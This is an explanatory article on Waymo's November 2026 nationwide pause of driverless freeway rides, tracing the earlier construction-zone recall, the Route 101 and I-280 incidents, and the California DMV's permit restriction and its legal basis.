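# Waymo's nationwide pause of freeway rides, November 2026

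## Waymo's freeway service before November 2026

On Wednesday 11 November 2026 Waymo, the biggest robotaxi company in the United States, stopped carrying passengers on freeways. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways the same day. Waymo's pause covered every market where it had sold freeway rides: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The DMV's order has no force in the last three, which are outside California. Waymo kept testing on freeways with trained employees behind the wheel, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), an Associated Press story. Rides on city streets continued, according to Dnistran's *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*.

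### The company and its cars

A robotaxi is a self-driving car that carries paying passengers without a human driver. Riders order one through a phone app, as they would an Uber.

Waymo grew out of the self-driving cars that a Stanford University team built in the mid-2000s for contests run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Google took on the project in 2009 and spun it out as a separate company in late 2016, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Google's parent, Alphabet, owns Waymo, which first opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By November 2025, Waymo was giving more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County alone, according to a company figure in CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025).

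For most of those years, Waymo's riders travelled in the Jaguar I-Pace, an electric SUV that Waymo fits with its own sensors and computers. The Jaguars use the fifth generation of the "Waymo Driver", the company's name for its driving hardware and software together. The sixth generation arrived with the Ojai, an electric van from the Chinese carmaker Zeekr. *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* (Washenko, 2026) reported that Waymo opened the van to all its riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles on 19 August 2026. Waymo is also preparing a third model, the Hyundai Ioniq 5. In a post of 8 July 2026, it announced that it had begun driving the car autonomously with the sixth-generation system and an "autonomous specialist", a trained employee who sits behind the wheel during tests.

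### From employee rides to five freeway markets

For its first five years of public service, Waymo carried paying riders only on surface streets. In January 2025, the company said it would start driverless rides for employees only on the 10 and the 405, two of the busiest freeways in Los Angeles. It gave no date for opening these rides to customers (Los Angeles Times, 2025). Employees and their guests took driverless freeway rides for more than a year before the public launch.

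Alongside those rides, Waymo tested on closed courses and in simulation to collect examples of rare events, such as system failures and crashes, and of moving between freeways and surface streets. Where it had too few examples, it generated artificial scenarios and varied how other road users behaved. According to the same DeepLearning.AI article, Waymo worked out protocols for driverless freeway driving with the California Highway Patrol, the state police force whose patrol cars were involved in one of the November 2026 incidents.

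Waymo launched freeway rides to the public on 12 November 2025, one day short of a year before the pause. Claims Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on Freeways in First for US* (2025) described the service as the first driverless freeway service from any robotaxi company in the country, running 24 hours a day in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Only some paying riders got access at first, starting with those who had signed up in the app to try new features, and Waymo promised to let in more over time.

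When Waymo launched freeway rides in the Bay Area, it also expanded its service area from San Francisco and parts of the Peninsula to include San José. The larger area covered roughly 260 square miles, with kerbside pickup at San José's airport. KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport* noted that this was only the second major airport in the nation where the robotaxis operated, after Phoenix's Sky Harbor. Freeway access and the expansion were connected because I-280 and US 101 are the usual routes between San Francisco and San José.

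Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025), published on launch day, listed the next freeway cities as Austin and Atlanta, "and beyond". Freeway service expanded in a different order.

When Waymo began carrying passengers in Miami in January 2026, it served a select group of riders in a 60-square-mile area and stayed off the highways (Dahlberg, *Waymo is now taking on riders in Miami*, 2026). In mid-April, it announced that it was opening the Miami service to everyone and adding highways. WSVN's *Waymo opens driverless rides to everyone in Miami, adds highway access* (2026) named Interstate 95, the Dolphin Expressway and the Palmetto Expressway. Riders still had to request early access to highway trips in the app.

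The start of freeway rides in Austin is harder to date. Robotaxi rides on the city's surface streets began on 4 March 2025, through the Uber app, according to Axios' *Uber riders might find no one in the driver's seat* (2025). In Axios' *What Waymo's future in Austin may look like* (28 April 2026), a Waymo representative said the company was still testing Austin's freeways with specialists behind the wheel and had no timeline to share. Austin was on the company's list of freeway markets by November, so Waymo must have opened the city's freeways to riders in the six and a half months between. It may have done so late in that period, because KPRC AM 950's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) named only Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles when freeway rides resumed at the end of July, after a pause of about two months that began in May. But that report also leaves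 out Miami, which had highway rides before the pause, so it is weak evidence about Austin.

Waymo had promised freeway rides in Atlanta as well as Austin, but Atlanta had no public freeway rides when the pause began. On 4 August 2026, Waymo wrote in *From the road* (2026) that it would soon start fully autonomous testing on Dallas freeways, which it called "the final step before offering these routes to public riders".

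Waymo usually introduced freeway service in these cities in stages. It first ran the cars on freeways with specialists at the wheel, ready to take over. It then ran them with nobody at the wheel, carrying only employees and guests, before admitting a limited group of customers and slowly widening it. The November 2026 pause returned all five markets to the first stage.

### Thirteen areas or fifteen

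Most of the cities Waymo serves never had freeway rides, though sources disagree on how many cities it serves. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), a CNN report, cites the company's figure: Waymo offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, the metropolitan areas where it offers rides to the public. A day later, Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, on the car site Motor1, reported that Waymo ran driverless rides in 15 metro areas.

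By the end of August 2026, Waymo was carrying members of the public in 11 areas: Phoenix, the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta, Miami, Orlando, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Nashville. Denver, San Diego and Tampa followed on 2 September, and *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) put the total at 14. Las Vegas became the 15th on 14 September, according to *Waymo's robotaxis are now available in Las Vegas* (Chen, 2026).

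(The number 15 was also in print a month earlier, in The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). But that article counted cities where Waymo was deploying driverless cars, and four of the 15 had yet to open to the public.)

The figure of 13 is very unlikely to be 15 minus Austin and Atlanta, because the same sentence of the CNN report lists Austin as one of the five freeway areas. Riders in those two cities get a Waymo car through Uber's app, and Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta* that Waymo will not launch its own app there until January 2028.

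A better guess is that the company counted only places where anyone can hail a ride. Waymo usually opens a city to people on a waiting list and drops the list later. It dropped the list in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa on 14 October, according to another of Waymo's *From the road* posts (2026). That announcement did not include Denver, where service had started on the same day as in San Diego and Tampa. If Denver and one other city still had a list in November, the count comes to 13. Waymo has not confirmed this, and the figure may have been out of date. The difference matters little for the pause, since freeway service had reached between a third and two-fifths of the network on either count.

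### Who regulates what

Two California agencies regulate driverless taxi services. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use public roads. It issues separate permits for testing and deployment, and a commercial service needs a deployment permit. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry passengers in driverless cars and charge fares.

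The DMV's main tool is the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a company has designed its automated vehicle to drive itself and has permission to let it do so. A company defines this domain when it applies for a deployment permit, which the DMV grants if it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk on the road. To expand the area later, the company must file an amended application and wait for approval before sending cars there. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) describes this procedure and Waymo's history under it. A domain can also shrink, and the California order of November 2026 in effect removed freeways from Waymo's.

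To charge for rides with no driver on board, a company needs approval from the CPUC, which requires a DMV permit, insurance and a "passenger safety plan". The plan has to explain, among other things, how riders will find the right car, how they can reach a human during the trip, and what the company will do if someone threatens them. When Waymo asked to extend its service in 2026, San Diego's transit agency objected that stalled cars might block its trolley tracks, and pointed to a power outage in San Francisco the previous December. The CPUC's staff replied that safe operation on public roads was a matter for the DMV, and approved the plan.

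The two-step approval can be slow. On 21 November 2025, nine days after the freeway launch, the DMV approved the Ojai van and a far larger territory covering the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California down to the Mexican border. The CPUC gave its approval on 14 August 2026, almost nine months later. Within five days, Waymo opened the Ojai to all riders in San Francisco and Los Angeles, and within three weeks it started public rides in San Diego.

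According to the DeepLearning.AI article, the CPUC cleared Waymo for freeway driving in March 2024. Waymo then waited about 20 months before selling a freeway ride because it did not yet consider its cars ready.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, regulates the safety of vehicles as products. It can investigate defects, and manufacturers must report safety defects to it, but it does not license taxi services or decide which roads they may use. NHTSA opened separate investigations of Waymo in 2024 and 2025 over alleged traffic violations.

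Waymo issued a software recall of nearly 4,000 vehicles earlier in 2026. In a software recall, the company formally notifies NHTSA of a safety defect and fixes it by changing the code, often while the cars stay in service, so no one has to take a car back to a dealer. KPRC AM 950 described Waymo's fix as an update to how the cars recognise a scene and choose a route around construction. This kind of recall doesn't affect the state permit, which the DMV used to take the cars off California's freeways.

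Regulators outside California have far fewer approvals to withdraw. When Waymo launched in Miami, the Miami Herald's *Waymo has launched in these parts of Miami* (2026) described the service as "not subject to routine regulation by any government agency". Arizona has nothing like California's double approval, in which one agency reviews the roads and another reviews the plan for passengers. Texas was paying closer attention by the spring of 2026. In the April interview with Axios, the Waymo representative said that the company does not resist regulation and was "engaged with the DMV" in Texas. NHTSA's powers over defects apply in every state. Nobody has reported an order from Florida, Arizona or Texas that required Waymo to leave the freeways in November, and the company itself decided to stop freeway rides in Miami, Phoenix and Austin.

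## The first freeway pause, May to July 2026

Waymo had already paused freeway rides once in 2026. The pause began in May, after its cars drove into freeway lanes closed for construction, and lasted ten weeks.

The most detailed account is NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the recall filing of 17 June. Manufacturers write these filings and NHTSA publishes them, so the dates and causes in the report come from Waymo.

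### Thirteen entries on three days

Waymo listed 13 closed-lane entries in the filing. Six happened in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. In all six, the cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. The other seven happened in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars already on the freeway drove between the cones marking off a closed lane next to their own. There were no reports of injuries or collisions in any of the 13 cases, according to Talk 650 KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026), an article on a Sacramento radio station's website.

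Twelve of the 13 cases fall on two days. Waymo's cars run the same software, so a road closure that confuses one of them can confuse every other one that comes along that night. Given the clustering, the seven Bay Area cars may well have met the same closure, but Waymo gave no locations more exact than the metropolitan area.

Thirteen may also be an undercount. Waymo wrote that it restricted freeway driving in May after considering "these and other events" but did not describe the others.

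Waymo first responded on 20 April, when its Field Safety Committee, an internal group, began a series of meetings about the Phoenix entries. The committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had put "operational mitigations" in place, including better awareness of freeway closures and a better response to them. The filing gives neither an end date for the restriction nor its location, but Parks reported in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* that it applied in Phoenix. Waymo's cars were driving on Bay Area freeways by 18 May, either because the restriction had never applied there or because Waymo had lifted it.

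Waymo had seven more entries within a month of its first attempted fix. The April measures did not necessarily fail, since a better list of planned closures can keep a car off a closed ramp, which was the problem in Phoenix. But the list does much less for a car that is already on the freeway and moves sideways through a line of cones. Waymo seems to have addressed only the part of the problem it had seen in April.

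### A passenger's account of 18 May

One of the seven Bay Area cars was probably carrying Elliot Slade, a San Francisco resident, and his fiancée. *Trapped in a haywire Waymo* (Johns, 2026) gives Slade's account. About five minutes into a trip back to the city on Highway 101, the car reached a construction zone, tried to merge into other lanes, and then drove into the zone. "There were signs. There were lights. There were cones," Slade said. The car went through the cones and immediately sped up. A highway patrol car followed, with someone shouting "Stop Waymo". The Waymo eventually left the construction zone and took an exit into a residential neighbourhood.

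Tangermann's *Waymo Pulled Its Cars From the Freeway After One Fled Police* gives more detail, drawing on Slade's interview with CBS. Slade thought the trouble started where several lanes merged and other cars were "all over the place". The Waymo drove fast for around 20 seconds and later pulled over. A company representative then asked the couple through the car's audio system whether they wanted to continue the journey, but they did not. Waymo offered Slade $40 in free rides.

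No source states outright that Waymo's count of seven includes Slade's ride, but the date fits. Press reports date his posts on X 19 May, which is a day late. Each X post has an ID number that encodes when it was posted, and the ID of one of Slade's posts shows a time of about 10:30 p.m. on 18 May in California. He wrote that it had happened "tonight", which puts the ride on 18 May.

This is one frightened passenger's recollection, and the video he posted with it is mostly audio. But Waymo's later repair supports two parts of his account. The company changed the software so that cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone and respond better to emergency vehicles there. It probably wouldn't have made those changes if its cars had already done both things well. Failing to respond properly to a siren behind the car is a serious fault, but "fled police" is a stretch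 because it implies an attempt to escape.

SFist (2026) reported that a second video from Slade showed that a remote Waymo operator had taken over the car before the episode began. In the filing, Waymo attributed the entries to its driving software and did not mention a remote operator's involvement in any of them. If an operator was guiding Slade's car, Waymo has not explained what that person could see or do.

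### Waymo leaves the freeways

The Field Safety Committee met on 19 May, the day after the Bay Area entries, and restricted freeway driving until the company could identify and address the root causes. Waymo confirmed the pause to the press on Thursday 21 May, so some reports date it to that day.

The pause covered San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, according to *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service* (Tolomia, 2026). Waymo separately stopped all service in Atlanta and some Texas cities that week because of flooding and storms. In the four freeway markets, rides on surface streets continued, but trips that would have used a freeway took longer.

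Austin is not on that list, and Waymo's list of cities for the return in late July also included Miami and omitted Austin. The sources don't give a date for the opening of Austin's freeways to riders, but it must have been after the May pause and no more than about three and a half months before the November one.

In May, Waymo explained the pause in very general terms, saying it was working to "integrate recent technical learnings into our software" and expected to resume the routes soon. It told reporters that the work concerned construction zones but, as SFist noted, cited no specific incident. The incident in Slade's video was the only one the public knew about until the recall filing four weeks later, which showed that six other cars had done much the same thing on the same day.

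Waymo said in its defence that its cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. At that rate, they would have made about 380,000 passes between 11 April and 18 May, or about 29,000 for each listed entry. The 10,000 figure appears to include construction on every kind of road, and most of Waymo's driving is on surface streets, where speeds are lower and a car can stop beside a confusing set of cones. The number of freeway closures the cars passed correctly would be more useful, but Waymo did not give it.

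### The June recall

Waymo took another three weeks to decide that the fault warranted a recall. Its Safety Board, a second internal body, reviewed the matter on 1 June, asked for more information on how the cars behaved around construction zones, and made the decision on 8 June. Waymo's report to NHTSA is dated 12 June, and the agency acknowledged it on 17 June.

The recall covered the fifth-generation driving system in 3,871 of Waymo's Jaguars. Waymo limited it to vehicles capable of driverless freeway operation. The company estimated that 100% of these vehicles had the defect, which is normal for a software fault because every car with the software has it, whether or not the car ever drove into a closed lane.

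Waymo said the defect was that, under certain circumstances, a car "may enter and drive at speed in freeway construction zones". It attributed this to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

At that point Waymo had not finished a repair, and the May pause was the interim measure. NHTSA wrote in its acknowledgement letter, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), that Waymo had restricted freeway driving while it developed the remedy. Waymo planned new software that would keep cars out of construction zones and detect when a car was already in one, along with "additional operational protocols".

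Waymo owns all 3,871 vehicles, so it had no customers to notify and could install the software itself.

### How a car can see cones and still drive between them

Waymo has not published a record of what the software did in any of the 13 cases, but its description of the defect and its list of repairs are enough for a rough reconstruction.

Nothing in the filing suggests that the cars failed to detect the cones as objects. They drove between the cones, and there were no reports of collisions.

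But a car can avoid every cone and still fail to recognize that a row of them closes a lane. A human driver sees the row as a wall, even though the gaps are wide enough for a car. Software that treats each cone as a separate obstacle may find a usable gap with an empty lane behind it. To recognize that the lane is closed, the system has to combine the cones with other evidence, such as signs, flashing lights and parked trucks, and conclude that together they mark a construction zone. This is the failure to "recognize the construction zone" in Waymo's description. It also fully explains the six Phoenix entries, where the cars missed a sign at a ramp.

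The software has to weigh a construction zone against other dangers as well as recognize it. If another car merges into the Waymo's lane, the Waymo could brake, hold its place or move left through the cones. The closed lane contains no traffic, so if the software treats the merging car as a grave danger and the construction zone as a mild one, it will rate moving left as the safest choice. Waymo described this as "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" but did not name the hazards. Slade's account of merging lanes, and of his car trying to change lanes before it went through the cones, would fit that description.

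The main concern for road workers is that if the car has not recognized that it is in a construction zone, the lane looks like a clear freeway lane and the car accelerates to freeway speed.

It is unknown how many of the seven Bay Area cars misjudged the priorities and how many failed to recognise the zone. NHTSA's form has a separate field for the cause of a defect, and Waymo left it blank.

Waymo described the repair in the version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that it submitted on 2 July. The new software recognises freeway construction zones better, gives them more weight against other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one. It also improves the response to emergency vehicles in that situation.

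Outside the car, Waymo also improved how it identifies planned closures in advance and gave its remote assistance staff more ability to help a car that has entered a construction zone. Scott Moura of UC Berkeley's Institute of Transportation Studies told Johns that highway construction agencies are already feeding data into exchanges that connect to vehicles. Such data should help most with closures like the ones in Phoenix, which were planned and could have been listed. It helps less when the crew puts the cones somewhere not in the plan, and the car has to work out the scene for itself.

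### The return in late July

Waymo began installing the new software on 16 June, the day before NHTSA's letter described the remedy as still under development. By 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had it.

Riders waited another month, until 29 July, when Waymo announced that freeway trips were back in Phoenix and would return "soon" in Miami, Los Angeles and the Bay Area, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). A spokesperson said the Bay Area and Los Angeles were only days behind, according to Barmann's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026). Access was again gradual. Riders joined an "interest list" in the app and waited for approval, and even then a car might stay off the freeway if Waymo had a reason to reroute it.

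Waymo publicly described the update as "advanced scene recognition" and routing changes. It left out the change in priorities, although it had named misplaced priorities as a cause of the Bay Area entries. Anyone who read only the July announcements would have thought the cars had simply failed to notice the construction.

Waymo was also confident enough to resume freeway rides near roadworks. Gizmodo's *Waymo Returns to Freeways After Recall* quoted a company statement that it was resuming freeway operations across its entire service area, "including areas with construction".

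The pause lasted 71 days for riders in Phoenix, counting from the committee's decision on 19 May, and somewhat longer elsewhere. Barmann counts the "six-week recall" from the recall filing in mid-June, which leaves out the first month of the pause.

The end of the pause could also be dated to 25 June, when Waymo "began to resume freeway operations", according to its July filing with NHTSA. That was nearly five weeks before it announced the return of paying riders. The company did not explain what the cars were doing on the freeways in between. They were most likely driving empty or carrying employees, since Waymo had used employee rides as the last step before it first opened freeways to the public. If so, the repaired software had been in use on freeways for about a month before customers returned.

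### Whose restrictions were they?

The May pause came up again in November, when the DMV explained why it was barring Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a statement by Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesman, that the latest incidents had come after "prior restrictions and corrective actions implemented following similar incidents on May 18, 2026". In the statement, he did not say who had implemented them.

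Waymo appears to have imposed the May restrictions itself, although the wording could suggest that the DMV did. If Waymo imposed them, the November order was not a second sanction for the same fault. Waymo told NHTSA that its own Field Safety Committee had imposed the restrictions of 19 May, and NHTSA also attributed the change to Waymo in its letter. The company told Gizmodo that it had "voluntarily restricted freeway operations" and had "proactively notified state and federal regulators". Neither the filing nor the letter mentions a DMV order. The pause also applied in Phoenix and Miami, where the DMV has no authority.

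Talk 650 KSTE alone reports that the pause began after "regulators identified" that the software did not reliably recognise construction zones. Its article is tagged "AI-assisted" and condenses other outlets' reports, so it deserves little weight against Waymo's dated chronology. Even if a regulator did find the fault first, that would not mean it ordered the pause.

Groveman probably meant Waymo's own restrictions, and the "corrective actions" were probably the software update and the operational changes that came with it, but the public record doesn't confirm this. The DMV may have asked for the pause informally, or agreed on conditions with Waymo that neither side published. It is also unclear whether the department reviewed the repair before Waymo resumed passenger rides on Bay Area freeways.

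## The November incidents and California's order

Freeway rides had been back for about three months when three Waymo cars drove into another construction closure on Route 101. The next day, a Waymo tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV cited both incidents when it barred the company's driverless cars from California's freeways.

The DMV dates the incidents to 5 and 6 November, according to ABC News, but some local coverage puts them a few days later. KQED wrote on 17 November that both had happened the week before, and *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (Barmann, 2026) placed the I-280 incident "early last week", which would mean 9 or 10 November. The confusion probably arose because the television station ABC7 shared a video of that incident on 10 November.

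### Three cars in a closure on Route 101

On Thursday 5 November, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, a city just south of San Francisco's airport. The DMV did not say in its public statement how the cars got in, how fast they were going or whether anyone was riding in them.

*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (MyNewsLA, 2026) quotes Waymo's reply, which referred to "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on Route 101 "that did not involve any injuries or collisions". "Encounter" is a mild word that could also describe a car driving correctly around a construction zone, but Waymo did not dispute that its cars had entered the zones.

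There seems to be no public footage of the three cars. Barmann connects a "construction zone video" with Burlingame, but the only such video he describes is the one Elliot Slade posted from his ride in May.

The DMV treated the Burlingame entry as a repeat of the 18 May incident, when seven Waymos drove into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area. The DMV did not name the model of the three cars in Burlingame. If they were Jaguars, they already had the software repair that Waymo finished installing in June. The June recall did not cover the newer Ojai vans. Waymo's November recall report lists other such entries in October and November.

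### The traffic break on Interstate 280

On Friday 6 November, the California Highway Patrol was clearing debris from northbound I-280 near John Daly Boulevard, just south of the San Francisco city line. Officers were running a traffic break, in which police cars weave across a freeway to slow or hold the traffic behind them. This gives a crew a few minutes of empty road without having to set up cones or signs.

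The video, filmed from the front row of the held traffic, shows a Waymo heading for an opening beside the patrol cars. One patrol car swerves across to close the gap, and the Waymo eventually drops back into line. The clip had more than 3.3 million views by 17 November, according to Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*.

Writers who watched the clip disagree about how aggressive the car was. Potter describes it edging towards the gap and hesitating. Barmann describes it "blasting past" the two patrol cars in the fast lane and then quickly trying to get around the one that swerved. Maxwell (2026) writes in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* that it sped past other traffic, came dangerously close to a patrol car and at one point put on its turn signal. All three agree that the car tried to pass the police, which is also the DMV's complaint.

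The Highway Patrol had not commented when Maxwell's article appeared on 11 November. It later told NBC Bay Area, according to Potter, that several officers had moved their cars to block the Waymo. It also said it had not been in contact with Waymo about the incident, before or afterwards.

Since 1 July, California has required robotaxi companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds and to direct their cars away from an area within two minutes of an official's request. Neither rule helps much in a traffic break, when an officer may have only a few seconds to react to a car coming up on one side.

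Potter found no report of a citation for the I-280 incident. *Driverless cars can now get citations* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that rules the DMV announced in April gave police the power to cite robotaxi companies for moving violations. The officer does this by filling in a "notice of noncompliance", which the company must pass to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer saw a danger to others and asked for a priority review.

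The California DMV can demand information from a company after any credible report of an incident, including reports on "publicly accessible platforms", so a viral video is enough. The DMV has not disclosed whether it made such a demand here.

The I-280 incident probably involved a different fault from the one on Route 101. Waymo's summer repair improved how the cars respond to emergency vehicles, but the company said that change applied in construction zones. In a traffic break, the main signal is the patrol car's own movement. Software that detects only a slow, erratic vehicle ahead will try to pass it. Barmann wondered whether a Waymo recognises police only when their lights are flashing. Waymo did not answer that question in its statement about the order, which discusses Route 101 but not I-280.

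### What the order forbids

On Wednesday 11 November, six days after the Burlingame entry, the DMV restricted Waymo's deployment permit, which covers paid rides for the public, and its driverless testing permit, which covers tests of cars with nobody in the driver's seat. The restrictions bar Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any freeway in California.

Potter mentions only the restriction on Waymo's deployment permit, but the restriction on its testing permit matters too. If only the deployment permit had been restricted, Waymo could have kept sending cars down Route 101 empty or with employees aboard. It could even have carried the public for free, which the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's rules for test cars, allows. After the May pause, Waymo put cars back on freeways nearly five weeks before it announced the return of paying riders.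 It cannot repeat that step in California until the DMV lifts the testing restriction.

Waymo can still legally carry passengers on surface streets and test on freeways with an autonomous specialist behind the wheel. Those tests fall under a third permit, the drivered testing permit, which is not among those the DMV said it had restricted. KQED's opening sentence, that the DMV had restricted Waymo from "operating or testing its autonomous vehicles" on freeways, is therefore too broad.

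Some coverage also described a ban from California's "highways". In everyday speech, "highway" often means a freeway, but California's Vehicle Code also uses the word for ordinary public streets, and a ban in that sense would have shut the service down.

Both incidents happened in the Bay Area, but the order also covers freeways in Los Angeles. The DMV did not explain the wider scope in its statement. The likely reason is that Waymo's cars use the same driving software in both regions, and a closure in Los Angeles looks much like one in Burlingame.

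### An imminent hazard without a crash

The DMV found that Waymo's driverless freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", where there are workers and equipment. It did not allege that a Waymo had hit anyone or anything.

The I-280 incident isn't part of that reason. Groveman, the DMV's spokesman, told KQED that it had contributed to the order, but the sentence stating the hazard is only about construction zones. The Burlingame entry matters more to the legal case than the viral video, though it was much less famous. Barmann's headline and opening line wrongly attribute the ban mainly to the video.

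The DMV's testing rules define "imminent hazard," and the definition also applies to the deployment rules. An imminent hazard exists when the way the cars operate creates a "substantial likelihood" that someone will be severely hurt, or that a severe injury will get worse, unless the company cuts back or stops its driving before the investigation is over. The DMV can therefore act without waiting for a crash or establishing why the cars misbehaved, if it judges that letting them keep driving during the investigation would be too dangerous.

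Waymo stressed the absence of injuries, but this is weak evidence that a severe injury is unlikely. The 13 closed-lane entries of April and May involved no reported injuries or collisions, and Waymo reported none on 5 November, which makes 16 entries without a reported crash. Even if one entry in six ended in a collision, which would be a very high rate, a run of 16 without any would happen about 5% of the time. The evidence is weaker still because the entries were probably not all independent, with several of the cars meeting the same closure on the same night.

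The DMV's definition requires a "substantial likelihood" of severe injury, but the department has not published an estimate of that likelihood or a count of the closures the cars passed correctly, so outsiders cannot check its judgment.

Still, the finding looks reasonable under the rules' definition, because the problem recurred. Waymo had diagnosed the fault, changed the software, told NHTSA about the repair and resumed freeway rides, and then its cars drove into a closure again, so neither the company nor the DMV could be confident about how often it would happen in future. A car travelling at freeway speed among people on foot could easily kill someone, while stopping the cars during an investigation delays riders somewhat.

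### The power to restrict a permit at once

The California DMV's legal powers come from regulations it had rewritten only months earlier. It published a draft for comment in April 2025 and revised it twice the following winter, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. The new rules were approved on 28 April 2026, less than three weeks before the Bay Area entries of 18 May. The DMV's 28 April press release, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), called them the most comprehensive in the nation.

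The rules for paid services are in the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. Section 228.22 lets the department use "incremental enforcement measures" when a problem does not call for a full suspension or revocation. It can

- cut the number of cars a company runs each day,
- cut the hours in which they run,
- shrink the operational design domain, for example by area, road type or weather, or
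- require a test driver or support staff in the car.

The California order is a cut by road type.

The same section allows an immediate restriction if the DMV determines there is an imminent hazard. Although section 228.22 deals with deployment permits, it refers here to a hazard from "autonomous vehicle testing", probably because the drafters copied the sentence from the testing rules. A lawyer for Waymo could argue that a taxi ride isn't a test, but that argument would be unlikely to succeed. Section 228.24 separately allows the DMV to restrict a deployment permit immediately if deployment itself poses an imminent hazard.

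Section 227.46 gives the DMV the same power to act at once on testing permits. Under section 227.48, the department "shall immediately" suspend, revoke or restrict the permit if it determines that testing poses an imminent hazard. Once the DMV had reached that conclusion about Waymo's driverless freeway tests, it had to choose one of those measures immediately.

The DMV's public statement gives no section number, so it is not certain which of these provisions the DMV relied on. All of them depend on the phrase "imminent hazard", which the DMV used.

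An earlier edition of the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* has a section on suspending or revoking a testing permit, but none devoted to restricting one. The new sections explicitly allow the DMV to restrict a permit without suspending or revoking it.

### Restriction or suspension

Waymo's cars could still carry passengers through San Francisco on 12 November because a restricted deployment permit remains valid for everything the restriction doesn't mention. A suspension would have barred all driverless taxi service under the permit.

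Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, received the harsher measure. It lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator, according to a California State Assembly document. The DMV restricted the same two permits in Waymo's case, but Cruise's driverless cars lost access to every public road in the state, including surface streets.

The DMV must normally give a company 30 days' written notice before suspending a deployment permit and 15 days' notice before suspending a testing permit. If there is an imminent hazard, it can suspend or restrict a permit without waiting. The DMV could therefore have suspended Waymo's whole California service on 11 November if it had judged that the imminent hazard extended to surface streets.

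It has not explained why the restriction covers only freeways. Speed is the likely reason. A car that misreads a row of cones at 25 miles an hour can usually stop before it reaches anyone, but at 65 it may not. This explanation fits the closed-lane entries well but the I-280 incident less well, because officers also direct traffic on city streets, and a car that misinterprets a patrol car's movements on a freeway may do the same at a junction.

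A restriction has no fixed end date. The company has to submit data on how it has dealt with the problem, and the DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied.

### Asking for a hearing

Under Section 228.26, a company that disagrees with an immediate restriction on its deployment permit can ask for a hearing within five days of receiving the order. The DMV must then provide the hearing within 21 days of the written request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime.

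The DMV's director conducts the hearing or appoints one of the department's own officers or employees to do so. In a suspension hearing, the company must show why the suspension should not continue, and the DMV may end it or keep it. In a revocation hearing, the DMV may uphold the revocation or reduce it to a suspension. The rules have no corresponding provisions for a restriction, presumably because the drafters added restrictions to an older text without fully updating it.

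If Waymo received the order on 11 November, its five days to request a hearing ended on Monday 16 November. A request that day would have meant a hearing by 7 December. The testing rules allow 60 days to demand a hearing, so Waymo could contest the restriction on its driverless tests into January 2027.

Waymo is not reported to have asked for either hearing. The company said it was working with the DMV "diligently and responsibly to resume freeway operations" and did not call the finding wrong, which suggests that it wanted to avoid a dispute. A hearing would have been unlikely to help anyway, because Waymo would have had to persuade the department that its cars could handle construction zones only weeks after three of them drove into one. Data on a repair would serve it better.

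### How the order became public

The order was in force for six days before the public heard of it. Maxwell's article appeared at 2:48 p.m. on 11 November, the day the restriction took effect. It described the I-280 video and listed the DMV's powers to restrict a company's fleet, service area and speeds, but gave no sign that the department was using them. Potter's detailed account of the traffic break, published early on 17 November, did not mention an order either.

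The news came out later that morning. Barmann, writing shortly after 11 a.m. in California, credited the San Francisco Chronicle with reporting the DMV's notice. Paoletto (2026) wrote in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the department gave the information in an email that Tuesday. KQED quoted a statement Groveman had sent to the station. The order's exact legal basis remains uncertain because the coverage relies on such statements and does not reproduce the order.

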